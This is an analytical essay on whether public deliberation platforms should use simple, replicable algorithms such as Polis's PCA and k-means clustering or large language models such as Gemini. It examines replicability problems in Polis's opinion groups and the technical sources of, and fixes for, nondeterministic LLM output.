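# Choosing between deep learning and simpler algorithms to support public deliberation: legitimacy against capability

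## What deliberation platforms compute and the proposed rule for choosing algorithms

A deliberation platform is software through which many people contribute ideas, react to the ideas of others and see a summary of the debate. Public bodies use these platforms to consult far more people than a meeting hall could hold. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (Grossi, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the platform Decidim supported more than 52,000 active participants during the Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU consultation. Nobody can read everything a group of that size writes, so algorithms select which contributions each person sees and produce the summary of the debate. Whoever runs the platform has to choose those algorithms.

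In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, the computer scientist Davide Grossi (2026) proposed a rule for choosing between deep learning and simpler algorithms. If a procedure that outsiders can repeat does a job at least roughly, it should perhaps take precedence over a deep-learning system that does the job better, unless the legitimacy of the decision matters little. A process is legitimate when it gives people, including those who lose, good reason to accept its result. Under this rule, a public body would give up some capability, meaning how well a method performs by a stated measure, for the sake of legitimacy.

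### A county with 3,940 ideas

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, is expected to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. In February and March 2025, residents could post ideas for the area's future on Polis, an open-source deliberation platform, and vote on each other's ideas. According to Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025), the public report on the exercise, 7,890 residents reacted 1,034,868 times. *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, by Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped run the exercise, puts the number of ideas at 3,940.

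The organisers summarised the public's ideas with a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Jigsaw's tool Sensemaker, running on Google's model Gemini, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and wrote a short summary of each topic. The housing summary mentions affordable homes, regulation of development, homelessness and the needs of students and older people. Jigsaw says the work took "minutes rather than months". Innovation Engine, the local firm that produced the report, marked the machine-written summaries with an asterisk and warned that conclusions "should be verified before use for decision making". The BG 2050 initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how volunteers in eight groups reviewed the public's feedback before any decision, added their own analysis and wrote recommendations, which went to the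 county government in April 2026.

The organisers could have used a published selection rule instead. In *Proportionality Press*, Maly, Nardi and Rey (2026) present a website, with open code, that applies voting rules to the comments and votes of past Polis conversations. The simplest rule picks the five comments with the most approvals. Another, the method of equal shares, gives each participant the same amount of virtual money and selects a comment when its supporters can jointly afford it. In a debate among activists about which political messages to put first, the five most popular comments all concerned policy. Equal shares replaced the least popular of them with a call to impeach Donald Trump. That comment had around 10% fewer approvals, but the share of participants who approved of at least one selected comment rose from 66% to 71%. The two rules chose the same five comments in 10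 of the 20 datasets.

One page of the website, *Together, we'll build the BG of 2050*, covers a separate Bowling Green conversation with 371 comments and explains each rule in a sentence or two. Residents who read it get a few sentences their neighbours wrote and a procedure they can run again, but not a digest of 12 topics. Five comments out of 3,940 would leave out most subjects. To pick five per topic, the county would first need a way to sort comments by topic, which is part of what it used Gemini for.

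National governments face the same choice. Mahajan (2026) observes that officials increasingly use AI to summarize public consultations, although there is no formal framework for auditing whether the summaries represent what people submitted. Mahajan uses Canada's 2025–2026 consultation on AI as a test case.

### The loop and the attitude matrix

Grossi describes a deliberation platform as a loop with three parts. The platform collects ideas, meaning any text a participant contributes, and then attitudes to those ideas, such as approval or disapproval. It uses both to show the state of the debate on an ordinary screen, so that everyone has a common view of it. Participants respond with new ideas and the loop repeats until the time set for the debate runs out. He compares the algorithms in the loop to a parliament's rules of order, because they determine who says what and when. He leaves out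 the final vote that some platforms hold. He also considers only written debates in which people take part at different times, since only those can plausibly grow to tens of thousands of users.

The attitude matrix is a table of these attitudes, with participants as rows and ideas as columns. In the invented example below, 1 means approval, 0 means disapproval and ★ means the attitude is unknown, usually because the participant never saw the idea.

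| | Night buses | Bike lanes | Riverfront park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | ★ |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | ★ |
| Dev | 1 | ★ | 0 |
| Ella | 0 | ★ | 1 |
| Finn | ★ | 0 | 1 |

Real matrices have far more gaps. Warren County's had about 31 million cells. If every reaction, including passes, filled one cell, residents filled about 3.3% of them, and the average resident answered about 131 of the 3,940 ideas. Gaps arise because people come and go, new ideas keep arriving, and eventually there are too many ideas for anyone to consider them all. Anything a platform reports about the whole group's views is therefore an estimate.

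### The functions

Several distinct jobs, or functions, make up the loop:

- Routing means deciding which contribution a given participant sees next. LiquidFeedback, a platform that political and civic groups in Europe use, shows everyone the same ordered list. Polis sends different ideas to different people, partly at random. The aim is to pick whatever best supports the debate, and how to put that aim into mathematics is still an open question.
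- A slate is a small set of contributions that stands in for the whole. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods for choosing one on real data from the platform Remesh. It finds clear trade-offs between them, and strong gains in representation from constraints that come out of voting theory.
- A ranking puts all the ideas in order. If approvals alone decide, the largest group can fill every place at the top. Under a proportional ranking, a group that makes up a third of the participants gets about a third of the places however far down one reads, as long as its members agree on enough ideas. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, add guarantees of this sort to rankings that would otherwise follow a score for quality or engagement.
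- An opinion map places participants on a plane, so that those who answered alike stand close together, and marks out groups among them. Polis is known for these maps, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, present as a way to scale deliberation.
- A text summary puts the debate into words: a digest by topic, a chart of arguments, or a statement that the group might endorse. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), a team from Polis's developers and the AI company Anthropic, ran pilot experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude helped to moderate and summarise Polis conversations. The Habermas Machine, an experimental mediator built on language models, drafts group statements.
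- Translation lets people who do not share a language take part in one debate. The Conference on the Future of Europe accepted contributions in the EU's 24 official languages.

The small matrix illustrates a simple solution to one of these jobs. Suppose the slate has room for two ideas. If the platform picks the ideas with the most approvals, it chooses night buses (four) and bike lanes (three), and the slate contains nothing that Ella or Finn is known to support. Grossi discusses two scores that researchers use to avoid this. Coverage counts the participants who approve of at least one idea on the slate. Harmonic scoring gives each participant 1 point for the first idea on the slate that they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and adds up the points.

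Buses and bike lanes have a coverage score of 4 and a harmonic score of 5.5. Buses and the riverfront park score 6 on both, so either score puts the park on the slate. If Finn withdrew his approval of the park, harmonic scoring would favor buses and bike lanes, 5.5 to 5, while coverage would still favor buses and the park, 5 to 4. Someone has to decide which score reflects the fairer idea of representation, because calculation can't settle that question.

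The calculation also treats an unknown attitude as a lack of approval. If Ella in fact likes bike lanes and Finn likes night buses, the popular slate already has something for everyone and the case for the park disappears. Even a short procedure with open code can mislead when most of the matrix is empty.

Routing, slates, rankings and opinion maps can all be computed from the matrix alone, but text summaries and translation require processing the words of the ideas. This affects any comparison between methods, because platforms use very different products at the same point in the loop. *Habermolt* (2026) compares five kinds of deliberation system, whose outputs include a map of clusters computed from votes and a consensus statement written by a language model. Whether two such products perform the same function depends on how broadly one describes the function. "Tell residents where the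 debate stands" covers both, but "Write a digest by topic" covers only one. Under the second description, a selection rule is excluded before anyone has compared it with Gemini.

### Simple algorithms and deep learning

Simple algorithms are fully specified procedures with few parameters, the adjustable numbers that govern how a method behaves. A voting rule needs little more than the size of the slate. K-means clustering, a standard grouping method, takes a chosen number of groups and looks for the division that minimises the squared distances between participants and the centre of their own group. Principal component analysis treats each participant as a point in a space with one dimension per idea and finds the plane closest to all the points, which yields a map. It computes weights from the data, one per idea for each axis of the map, but the matrix and a textbook formula determine them.

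Deep learning uses large neural networks, which transform their input through many layers of small calculations. The parameters of these calculations are set by training on data. The network learns which features of the raw material matter, so engineers don't have to list them. In deliberation, the main example is large language models. Grossi puts their parameters in the trillions, and almost everything that shaped the values of those parameters came from outside the debate the model is summarising.

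It would be a mistake to read this contrast as a choice between AI and no AI. Grossi himself calls dimensionality reduction and clustering "long-established AI algorithms", of the type known as unsupervised learning because they find patterns without examples that people have labelled. Officials take a similar view in Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Algoritme Polis*, the Dutch province's entry for Polis in its register of algorithms. They attribute the platform's workings to advanced statistics and machine learning, and link to the open code. (The province also helped to fund Grossi's paper, and the register names his institute as the one studying the Polis algorithm in the Netherlands.)

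The EU's legal definition of AI divides algorithms differently from Grossi's rule. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list clustering and dimensionality reduction among the machine learning techniques that can make a system AI under the EU's AI Act. They exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote, and software that only describes data, such as a program that runs statistics on opinion polls. A count of approvals would presumably fall outside the definition, but lawyers could argue either way about an opinion map. A city that banned "AI" from its consultations might therefore lose Polis's maps, even though Grossi's rule favours them.

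### The rule and its argument

Grossi states the rule in a single sentence near the end of a paper that mostly lists mathematical problems. If an algorithm without deep learning can deliver a function central to a platform "even approximately", it "should perhaps be preferred" to a deep-learning algorithm that delivers the same function, "possibly to a higher standard". The rule doesn't apply when the legitimacy of the decision is not particularly salient, such as in "high-frequency, low-stakes decisions".

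The "perhaps" makes this rule a default that good reasons can override. Grossi asks for "a certain level of caution" with deep learning but thinks it could be extremely useful for some jobs, such as automatic translation. The rule hardly applies to translation unless a simpler method can do it at all. Even when deep learning is useful, he holds, it involves some loss of legitimacy that somebody should weigh. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) are stricter about binding votes. In *Rules Before Oracles*, they accept only legible rules, however well an opaque system performs.

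The exception depends on the stakes of a decision, meaning how much it matters to the people it affects and how hard it is to reverse. In Warren County, the platform chose what to show a resident next about a million times, and each choice mattered very little. The summary for the volunteers was produced once and influenced how they read everything afterwards. The exception appears to cover the routing but leave the summary under the rule, although a million small choices could add up to a large influence.

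Grossi's case for the rule is brief enough to set out in full:

1. Democratic decisions must be transparent.
2. Transparency means that people can easily replicate the process that led to an outcome. Where an algorithm did the work, they must be able to replicate the computation.
3. Nobody can feasibly replicate the computation behind a large language model's output, because it involves trillions of hidden parameters. This holds even for someone who has the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's chance choices.
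4. If nobody can replicate a computation in practice, nobody can in principle justify it to a user.
5. A democratic process that rests on such a computation may therefore lose legitimacy, at least where the stakes are high.

These steps need different kinds of support. Engineers can test whether a model's output is repeatable, but the link between repeating a computation and justifying it is a matter of political philosophy. Grossi states this link without arguing for it separately, and he offers no experiment on how participants react to either kind of algorithm.

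Much also depends on how transparency is defined. In their earlier white paper, Grossi, Hahn and colleagues asked organisers to document each step traceably, so that they can show that an outcome did not result from "arbitrariness or manipulation". A county using a language model could meet that standard by publishing the comments, the instructions to the model, its output and every later edit. The case against language models relies on a stricter standard, that the computation be easy to replicate.

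Even if the five steps hold, they show only that deep learning reduces legitimacy. The rule's preference for an approximate method is justified only if this loss usually outweighs what the better method would add. A county whose alternative to Gemini is a list of five comments may reasonably doubt that it does.

The argument relies throughout on replicability, meaning that an outsider can repeat the computation from the published data and code and get the same result. Interpretability, meaning that a person can follow why these inputs gave this output, is a separate property and is not among the premises. An engineer with a copy of a model and all its settings might reproduce a summary exactly without knowing why it mentions parking and leaves out the airport. Conversely, a human facilitator can give clear reasons for a summary that no colleague would write in the same words. Grossi thinks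 language models fail the replicability test because they have so many parameters, but that seems to bear more directly on following a computation than on repeating it, since a machine does the repeating.

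## Interpretable and replicable: two properties tested on Polis

Polis contains no neural network, and its developers publish its code. It fills the gaps in the attitude matrix with averages, then uses principal component analysis to place participants on a plane and k-means to sort them into groups. It is the kind of software that Grossi's rule favours. In 2026 a researcher tried to repeat its computation for 112 past conversations. For 70 of them he got the same number of groups as Polis had reported, but he could not recover the groups themselves.

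### Four properties

Besides being interpretable (a person can follow it) and replicable (an outsider can repeat it), an algorithm can be open source, meaning that its authors publish the code and let anyone run and change it. Its outputs can also be contestable, meaning that the people they affect can challenge them before someone who must answer and has the power to correct them.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. If a council draws five comments out of a hat to discuss, everyone understands how they were chosen, but nobody can repeat the draw, so the process is interpretable without being replicable. Now suppose the council publishes all the votes, promises to discuss the five comments with the most approvals, and counts the approvals with software whose code is secret. Anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat the count, so the process is replicable even though the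 software is not open source.

Algorithms much simpler than deep learning can also be hard to interpret. On Community Notes, users of X (formerly Twitter) attach fact-checking notes to posts and rate one another's notes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the algorithm as learning numbers for the users and notes that best approximate the ratings people gave, then using those numbers to estimate the missing ratings. An engineer with the data and code could rerun this, but a user who asked why a note failed would still get an answer in terms of learned numbers whose meaning nobody defined beforehand.

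Polis is open source, but participants can hardly contest its moderators' decisions. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) reports that people who submit a statement are not told whether the moderators accepted it. In the conversations that Gelauff could classify by type, organisers rejected about 45% of the 37,366 submitted statements. A few large conversations account for much of this. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations where participants could get through most of the statements, and 30% in those where the list was open-ended. Participants could look up whether a statement was accepted by checking the exported data, if the organiser published it and they knew to look there.

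### Who has to be able to repeat it

Grossi wants people to be able to replicate a computation "easily", but he does not specify which people. Any citizen who can use a spreadsheet can count approvals. Replicating principal component analysis takes a trained volunteer but little equipment, because anyone with some programming experience can run the classic Polis pipeline with *red dwarf*, a free Python package. A funded auditor can also demand records from the operator and rent the hardware to run a large model. Few methods beyond counting and short voting rules will pass if any citizen must be able to replicate them, though some language models might pass if replication by a funded auditor is enough.

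Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on this question for elections in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*. The case concerned the 2005 federal election, when roughly two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only electronically and counted them internally. A federal institute had examined sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the test reports, citing company secrets. The court held that this use of the machines was unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the central steps of an election "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge".

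The judges found that official testing could not replace the citizen's own check, and that publishing the source code would add little because only specialists can evaluate it. They also found a recount inside the machine inadequate, because it would add up the same stored votes again without showing whether the machine had recorded them correctly. They were willing to accept a machine that prints a slip which the voter checks and officials keep for a later count.

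This differs from asking for a replicable computation. Citizens can count paper slips by hand to confirm a result, even if the software is secret and nobody can rerun it. An open program without slips would still fail the German test, even if a dozen experts had rerun it. On a deliberation platform, the closest equivalent to the slips is the published table of votes, which a resident can use to check that 62% of voters agreed with a comment. The Polis export also lists the group that the software assigned to each participant, so the resident can check the percentage within a group. But counting votes won't show why the software put a participant in that group. Polis's opinion map would therefore probably fail the German test even if every expert could reproduce it.

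The judgment does not bind deliberation platforms. The judges tied the requirement to parliamentary elections, through which citizens hand over state power, and a consultation does not elect anyone. They also allowed limited exceptions, such as postal voting, which reduces public scrutiny but lets more people vote. An organiser could make a similar argument for software that lets 50,000 people take part in a debate. The judges gave no weight to speed, partly because officials could count paper ballots within hours. That reason doesn't apply to Warren County, where the alternative to a summary in minutes was months of reading.

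### How Polis draws its map

Small and colleagues, who build Polis, describe its pipeline in their 2021 paper. The software records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where a participant has not voted on a comment, it fills in the average of the votes that other people cast on it.

In the invented matrix of six residents, four people approved of night buses and Ella disapproved, so the average vote is 0.6. Finn never saw the idea, so the software enters 0.6 for him. But Finn likes the riverfront park, as Ella does, and rejects the bike lanes that most supporters of the buses want. Someone who knew him might have guessed he would vote against the buses.

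Grossi objects that filling in empty cells attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. The effect is somewhat limited because principal component analysis first subtracts each column's average, which turns every filled cell into zero and so treats Finn as exactly average on night buses. Polis calculates the percentages it reports for each comment from votes people actually cast. The objection therefore applies mainly to Finn's position on the map and the group he is placed in as a result.

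Polis also fills in each author's vote on their own statement as agreement, without asking, a practice Grossi does not discuss. Gelauff could predict authors' views from their other votes for 6,980 statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of them. These predictions are noisy, so the share of wrongly recorded votes may be much lower. Still, people do sometimes post a claim to see what others think of it.

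Polis generally leaves participants with fewer than seven votes off the map, because they would clump together in the middle. It makes exceptions for people who answered everything available to them and for very small conversations. Small and colleagues call the seven-vote threshold "somewhat arbitrary". In Gelauff's data, a quarter of the 113,257 participants cast fewer than seven votes in their first session, and only about 8.5% came back for a second.

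Principal component analysis then finds the plane closest to all the participants. In symbols, its task is to:

minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − pᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is participant i's row in the filled matrix, pᵢ is the point on the plane nearest to xᵢ, and the bars denote straight-line distance. The points pᵢ form the map.

The map leaves out more in some debates than in others. In Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber, the horizontal axis captured 22% of the variation in the votes and the vertical axis 6.2%. The horizontal axis was easy to interpret because it separated Uber's supporters from its opponents. The vertical axis seemed to follow attitudes to regulation. But the map left out more than 70% of the variation, so two people could appear close together on it and still disagree about many comments.

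Grossi notes that principal component analysis is not designed for yes-or-no data. He also asks whether its objective can be justified democratically. The formula adds up errors over everyone, so a plane that describes a large majority well can describe a small minority badly and still have the lowest total. He would like methods that limit information loss with some guarantee of fairness or representation, as researchers have already developed for rankings.

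Polis then corrects the map for missing votes. Because filled cells become zeros, people who voted on few comments end up near the centre whatever they think. To correct this, it multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of comments and Cₚ is the number that the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 out of 100 comments ends up twice as far from the centre as before. For the average resident of Warren County, who voted on about one idea in 30, the factor would be about 5.5.

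Small and colleagues describe this correction as "somewhat ad hoc". It treats the comments a person answered as typical of the rest, although Polis tends to show the most revealing comments first. They also report a bug that weakened the correction by counting comments removed by moderators as if the participant had voted on them. Anyone reproducing a map from that period would have to reproduce the bug too.

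K-means now sorts the points into groups by minimising

Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

where the inner sum runs over the participants x in group j and μⱼ is the group's centre, the average position of its members. Polis does this in two passes. It first forms up to 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data it has to send to people's screens, and then combines them into the groups that it reports.

Grossi worries about people who don't fit into any group. If ten participants are at position 0 on a line, ten are at position 10 and one is at position 5, splitting them into two groups leaves the person in the middle about 4.5 from the centre of their group, while its other members are less than 0.5 from it. The report would then count this person among people who hold a quite different view. Grossi points to fair clustering algorithms, which build guarantees for individuals or groups into the objective.

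To choose the number of groups, the software runs k-means for each number from two to five (fewer in tiny conversations) and keeps the one with the best overall silhouette coefficient. For one participant, the silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the others in the same group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. It is close to 1 when the participant is much closer to their own group than to any other, and negative when another group would have been a better fit.

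Polis compares different numbers of groups, starting at two, so it always divides the participants, even if they agree about nearly everything. To keep the number of groups from changing back and forth as votes come in, Polis only switches to a new number after it has come out best in four updates in a row.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, a page of the developers' documentation, acknowledges that there is "no one 'right way'" to detect groups and defends k-means as limited but "relatively predictable and easy to interpret". That seems fair for each step separately, since a patient reader can follow an average or a distance. It is less clear that a participant could follow the whole chain, from a filled-in cell through a rescaled projection to a group label. Grossi's doubts about the objectives would remain even if everyone could follow and repeat every step, because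 a replicable map can still represent people unfairly.

### Gelauff's recomputation

Organisers of a Polis conversation can publish a report, which makes an anonymous data export available. Gelauff, a research scientist who did this work in a personal capacity, searched the web for such exports and obtained usable data for 271 conversations. He analysed 119 of them in detail. Most of those he left out had fewer than 100 voters or no clear voting period. The 119 conversations contain 6.9 million votes, and the median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The largest, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen in 2018, had more than 33,000 participants. The collection is not a random sample of Polis conversations, since it includes only those whose data Gelauff could find, and a single Slovak organisation ran 22 of them.

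Gelauff then recomputed the number of opinion groups from the final votes in each conversation, using the same range of possible group numbers as Polis. He changed only the starting point. In live use, Polis updates the map repeatedly as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous one's final state. Gelauff calls this a "warm path" and replaced it with a single clustering of the final votes.

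This was possible for 112 conversations. The recomputed number matched the reported one in 70, was higher in 33, and was lower in 9.

| Number of groups | Share of conversations, as Polis reported | Share of conversations, as Gelauff recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The recomputation matched the number of groups Polis reported in 62.5% of cases. Always guessing "two" would have matched more often, because Polis reported two groups in about three-quarters of the conversations. Even when the number matches, the groups may not contain the same people. Gelauff tried to recover the reported groups themselves from the exports but could not do so "in any meaningful way".

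He does not claim that his numbers are more correct than those Polis reported. Both come from the same votes and nearly the same method, and he leaves open which suits a given conversation better. His reconstruction could also explain part of the mismatch, since he found several bugs in the codebase he was working with, and no second team has yet repeated the exercise. But the main obstacle, which doesn't depend on his skill, is that the export contains only the final state, without the earlier states or the times at which the software computed them. A funded auditor would lack the same information, unless the operator had kept records that the export leaves out.

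The number of groups affects what a platform tells the public. Polis scores a comment for consensus by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose 80% of group A and 80% of group B agree with one comment, while 95% of A and 70% of B agree with another. Ignoring a small statistical adjustment, the scores are 0.64 and 0.665, so the second comment ranks higher. Now suppose the software splits B into two equal halves. The first comment still has 80% support in every group, but the second has 100% in one half of B and 40% in the other. Without any change in votes, the scores fall to 0.512 and 0.38, and the first comment now ranks higher.

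Organisers also use the opinion groups to plan the next stage. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, describe a deliberation on AI regulation by vTaiwan, the Taiwanese process that also ran a consultation on Uber. The Polis report identified five opinion groups. In their method, moderators of the face-to-face discussion invite people from different groups to explain their views. If a fresh analysis had found two groups instead of five, the moderators might have invited a different range of speakers.

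### Why the groups are stable but hard to recover

Another of Gelauff's results seems to contradict this, and a reader could take it as proof that the groups are replicable. Polis starts its first principal component analysis from a random point. Gelauff ran the computation with six different random starts on each of 180 conversations, and the grouping was byte-for-byte identical in 97.8% of cases.

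The test varied the random start of power iteration, the method Polis uses to find the axes of its map. Power iteration begins with an arbitrary direction and repeatedly adjusts it towards the direction in which the votes vary most, so nearly every start leads to the same axes.

Where the centres start can have a more lasting effect in k-means. The algorithm assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, four participants at the corners of a rectangle 3 units wide and 1 unit high might be divided into two groups. The best division pairs the two left corners and the two right corners, with a total squared distance to the centres of 1. But if the centres start in the middle of the top and bottom edges, k-means pairs the top corners and the bottom corners and stops there, with a total of 9. Polis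 starts each update from the previous update's centres, and the export does not preserve that sequence of centres.

The rule of four wins in a row also makes the result depend on history. Suppose Polis has been reporting two groups and three becomes the better number with the last votes of the conversation. Polis will still report two groups if it processes those votes in three updates, but it will report three if it processes them in four. The same final votes can therefore give different results depending on how often a background program happened to run. This could help explain why most of Gelauff's mismatches were upward, if groups tend to become more distinct as votes accumulate, although his data are not enough to establish this.

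Moderation makes the history still harder to reconstruct. When a moderator removes a statement, Polis sets its votes to zero from the next update onwards, but until then they affect the groups. The full dataset contains 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected. The export records that a statement was rejected but not when, so an outsider can't tell which updates included those votes.

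So the two results are compatible. An operator who replayed the same votes in the same batches, with the same moderation decisions at the same times, would very probably get the same groups regardless of the random start. An outsider with only the export can't replay the process this way, because the export doesn't show how the votes were batched or when the moderation decisions were made.

### What would repair it

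The first repair is to keep better records. Gelauff writes that the exports "record what happened, but almost never when". He recommends that platforms log the settings throughout a conversation, the timing of moderation and recomputation, and what each participant saw. For the map alone, a fairly short log might be enough. The export already gives the time of each vote. If it also gave the random start, the code version, and the time of each update and moderation decision, an outsider could in principle replay the conversation from the beginning. Storing the axes, group centres and counter after each update would let the outsider check any single step without replaying the rest. Some of the tools for this exist. Polis Community's *API Reference*, the documentation for Red Dwarf, describes a version of k-means that accepts starting centres from the user.

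The second repair is to run a fresh final analysis after voting has closed. The organiser can clean the data, run the whole pipeline once from a stated starting point, and publish the data and code with the result. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis at this stage and make their priorities explicit. To guard against the rectangle problem, they could run k-means from many starting points and keep the division with the lowest total.

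The log is still needed even if the votes are analysed afresh. Participants see the live map during the conversation and may react to it, so a final map with different groups describes a debate that people held while looking at a different map. A fresh analysis also lets organisers try two, three and four groups after the votes are in and pick the version that suits the council best. Publishing the method before voting closes would remove most of that temptation.

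Neither repair requires a more sophisticated algorithm or makes the map less capable. Polis has good engineering reasons to carry its state forward, because updates converge faster and participants don't see the number of groups fluctuate. But those choices made a simple, open-source method impossible to replicate from its published data. Gelauff needed considerable expertise to establish this, and he used AI coding tools to help write and run his analysis. Such tools may let many more volunteers attempt the same work, although the German judges would presumably object that a citizen who uses one program to check another still has to trust something they cannot inspect.

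This makes Grossi's rule harder to apply. A county that chose Polis for replicability would also need to ask for the update log and have someone outside the county try to reproduce the groups before officials relied on them.

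## Whether a language model's output can be reproduced

Grossi holds that the computation behind a language model's output involves trillions of parameters, so nobody can feasibly replicate it. Suppose a resident of Warren County distrusts the housing summary that Gemini wrote. She might ask whether Google could produce the same text again from the same comments, or whether she could do it herself. If a second summary used different words, she might ask whether it covered the same subjects. Even if the two summaries matched exactly, she might want to know why they mention homelessness but leave out her comment. These questions have different answers, and the number of parameters matters most for the last one, about why the summary includes some subjects and omits others.

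### Why the same prompt can produce different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one with a high score. The choice usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

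In practice, a language model's output often can't be reproduced. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports a test in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

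The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, but they add long lists of numbers in every layer, so the order can still change the totals.

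The order changes because servers save time by processing several users' requests together, as a batch. The batch size affects how the software divides each long sum among a chip's processors. The same request may therefore get slightly different scores at night, when it shares the chip with three others, than at noon, when it shares the chip with thirty. The content of the other requests made no difference in the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026).

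Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model can answer the same request differently because its output depends on the other requests processed in the same batch. Someone who knew the whole batch could predict the output, but a user sees only their own request. Engineers had often blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab argues that this plays almost no part, since a chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data returns exactly the same result. Polis's opinion groups are also hard to recover, because they depend on how the software batched the votes, which the export doesn't record.

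Most rounding errors don't change which token the model picks, because one token is much more probable than the rest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the two most probable tokens at 2.6 million positions in text from three small models. The top token was typically at least 50 times as probable as the second. But at about 1% of positions it was at most 11% more probable, and at that rate a 1,000-token summary would contain about ten such positions. Changing a single token can change all the text after it, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

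### Making the output repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open program for running language models, built a deterministic mode on this work.

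The remedy slows the server down, even for users who don't need it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% less text per second when every request used it. When one of 11 simultaneous requests required repeatable output, all 11 had to use the slower kernels and the total speed fell by 56%.

An alternative, LLM-42, generates text the fast way and then checks it. The check recomputes recent tokens in fixed-size blocks, so that it always adds numbers in the same order. If the two versions differ, the program discards the text from the first difference onward and continues from the recomputed token. Only requests that need repeatable output go through the check.

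*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard kernels and controls the shape of the batch. It pads requests with filler so that the protected request is always in the same position in a batch of the same dimensions. In timing tests on the models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, batch-invariant kernels took more than twice as long as standard software, while BlockLock took less than 7% longer on average. BlockLock slowed some workloads more; in a further test, one group of four requests took 43.5% longer.

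Cankaya keeps records of the calculation without changing it. Repeated runs of unmodified software matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, weights (the values of the model's parameters), software versions, division of work between chips and batch size. Only the batch size varies from moment to moment, so the operator has to log one extra number per step.

| Method | What it controls | Result | Cost |
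|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | Order of every sum | 1,000 of 1,000 texts identical | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | Order of sums in the check | Repeatable by design | About 2% less speed when one request in 11 needs it |
| BlockLock (Qi and colleagues) | Shape of the batch | All pairs of runs identical, against 53% with ordinary batching | 0.5–0.8% or 5.4–6.9% more time, depending on the software |
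| Record-keeping (Cankaya) | Nothing; the operator logs the batch size | Repeated runs identical to the last bit | One number per step |

These tests used different models and machines, so the overheads are only roughly comparable. BlockLock's guarantee holds for one fixed batch size and one set of hardware and software. BlockLock was tested only on models that use all their parameters for every token, whereas most of the largest models use only some of them. Cankaya's tests included models of the second type, and all of them except Kimi-K2-Thinking gave repeatable results. That model's results varied because the software that unpacks its compressed weights adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

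Deliberate randomness is easier to deal with. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the Habermas Machine generates many candidate group statements (32, for example) and picks one through a simulated election, so the candidates must differ. Gond and colleagues note that SGLang's deterministic mode draws the same token whenever the input and the random seed are the same. As Grossi says, the seed alone is not enough on an ordinary server, where the order of the sums can still change. But an operator who controls or records that order can repeat a randomised run too.

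### What an outsider would need

An outsider may not own the same chips as the operator. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the chips can change a model's responses even at temperature zero. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of Nvidia chip. The text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the test. They then wrote kernels that add in the same order on every chip. This removed the differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and left one problem with different text in the other.

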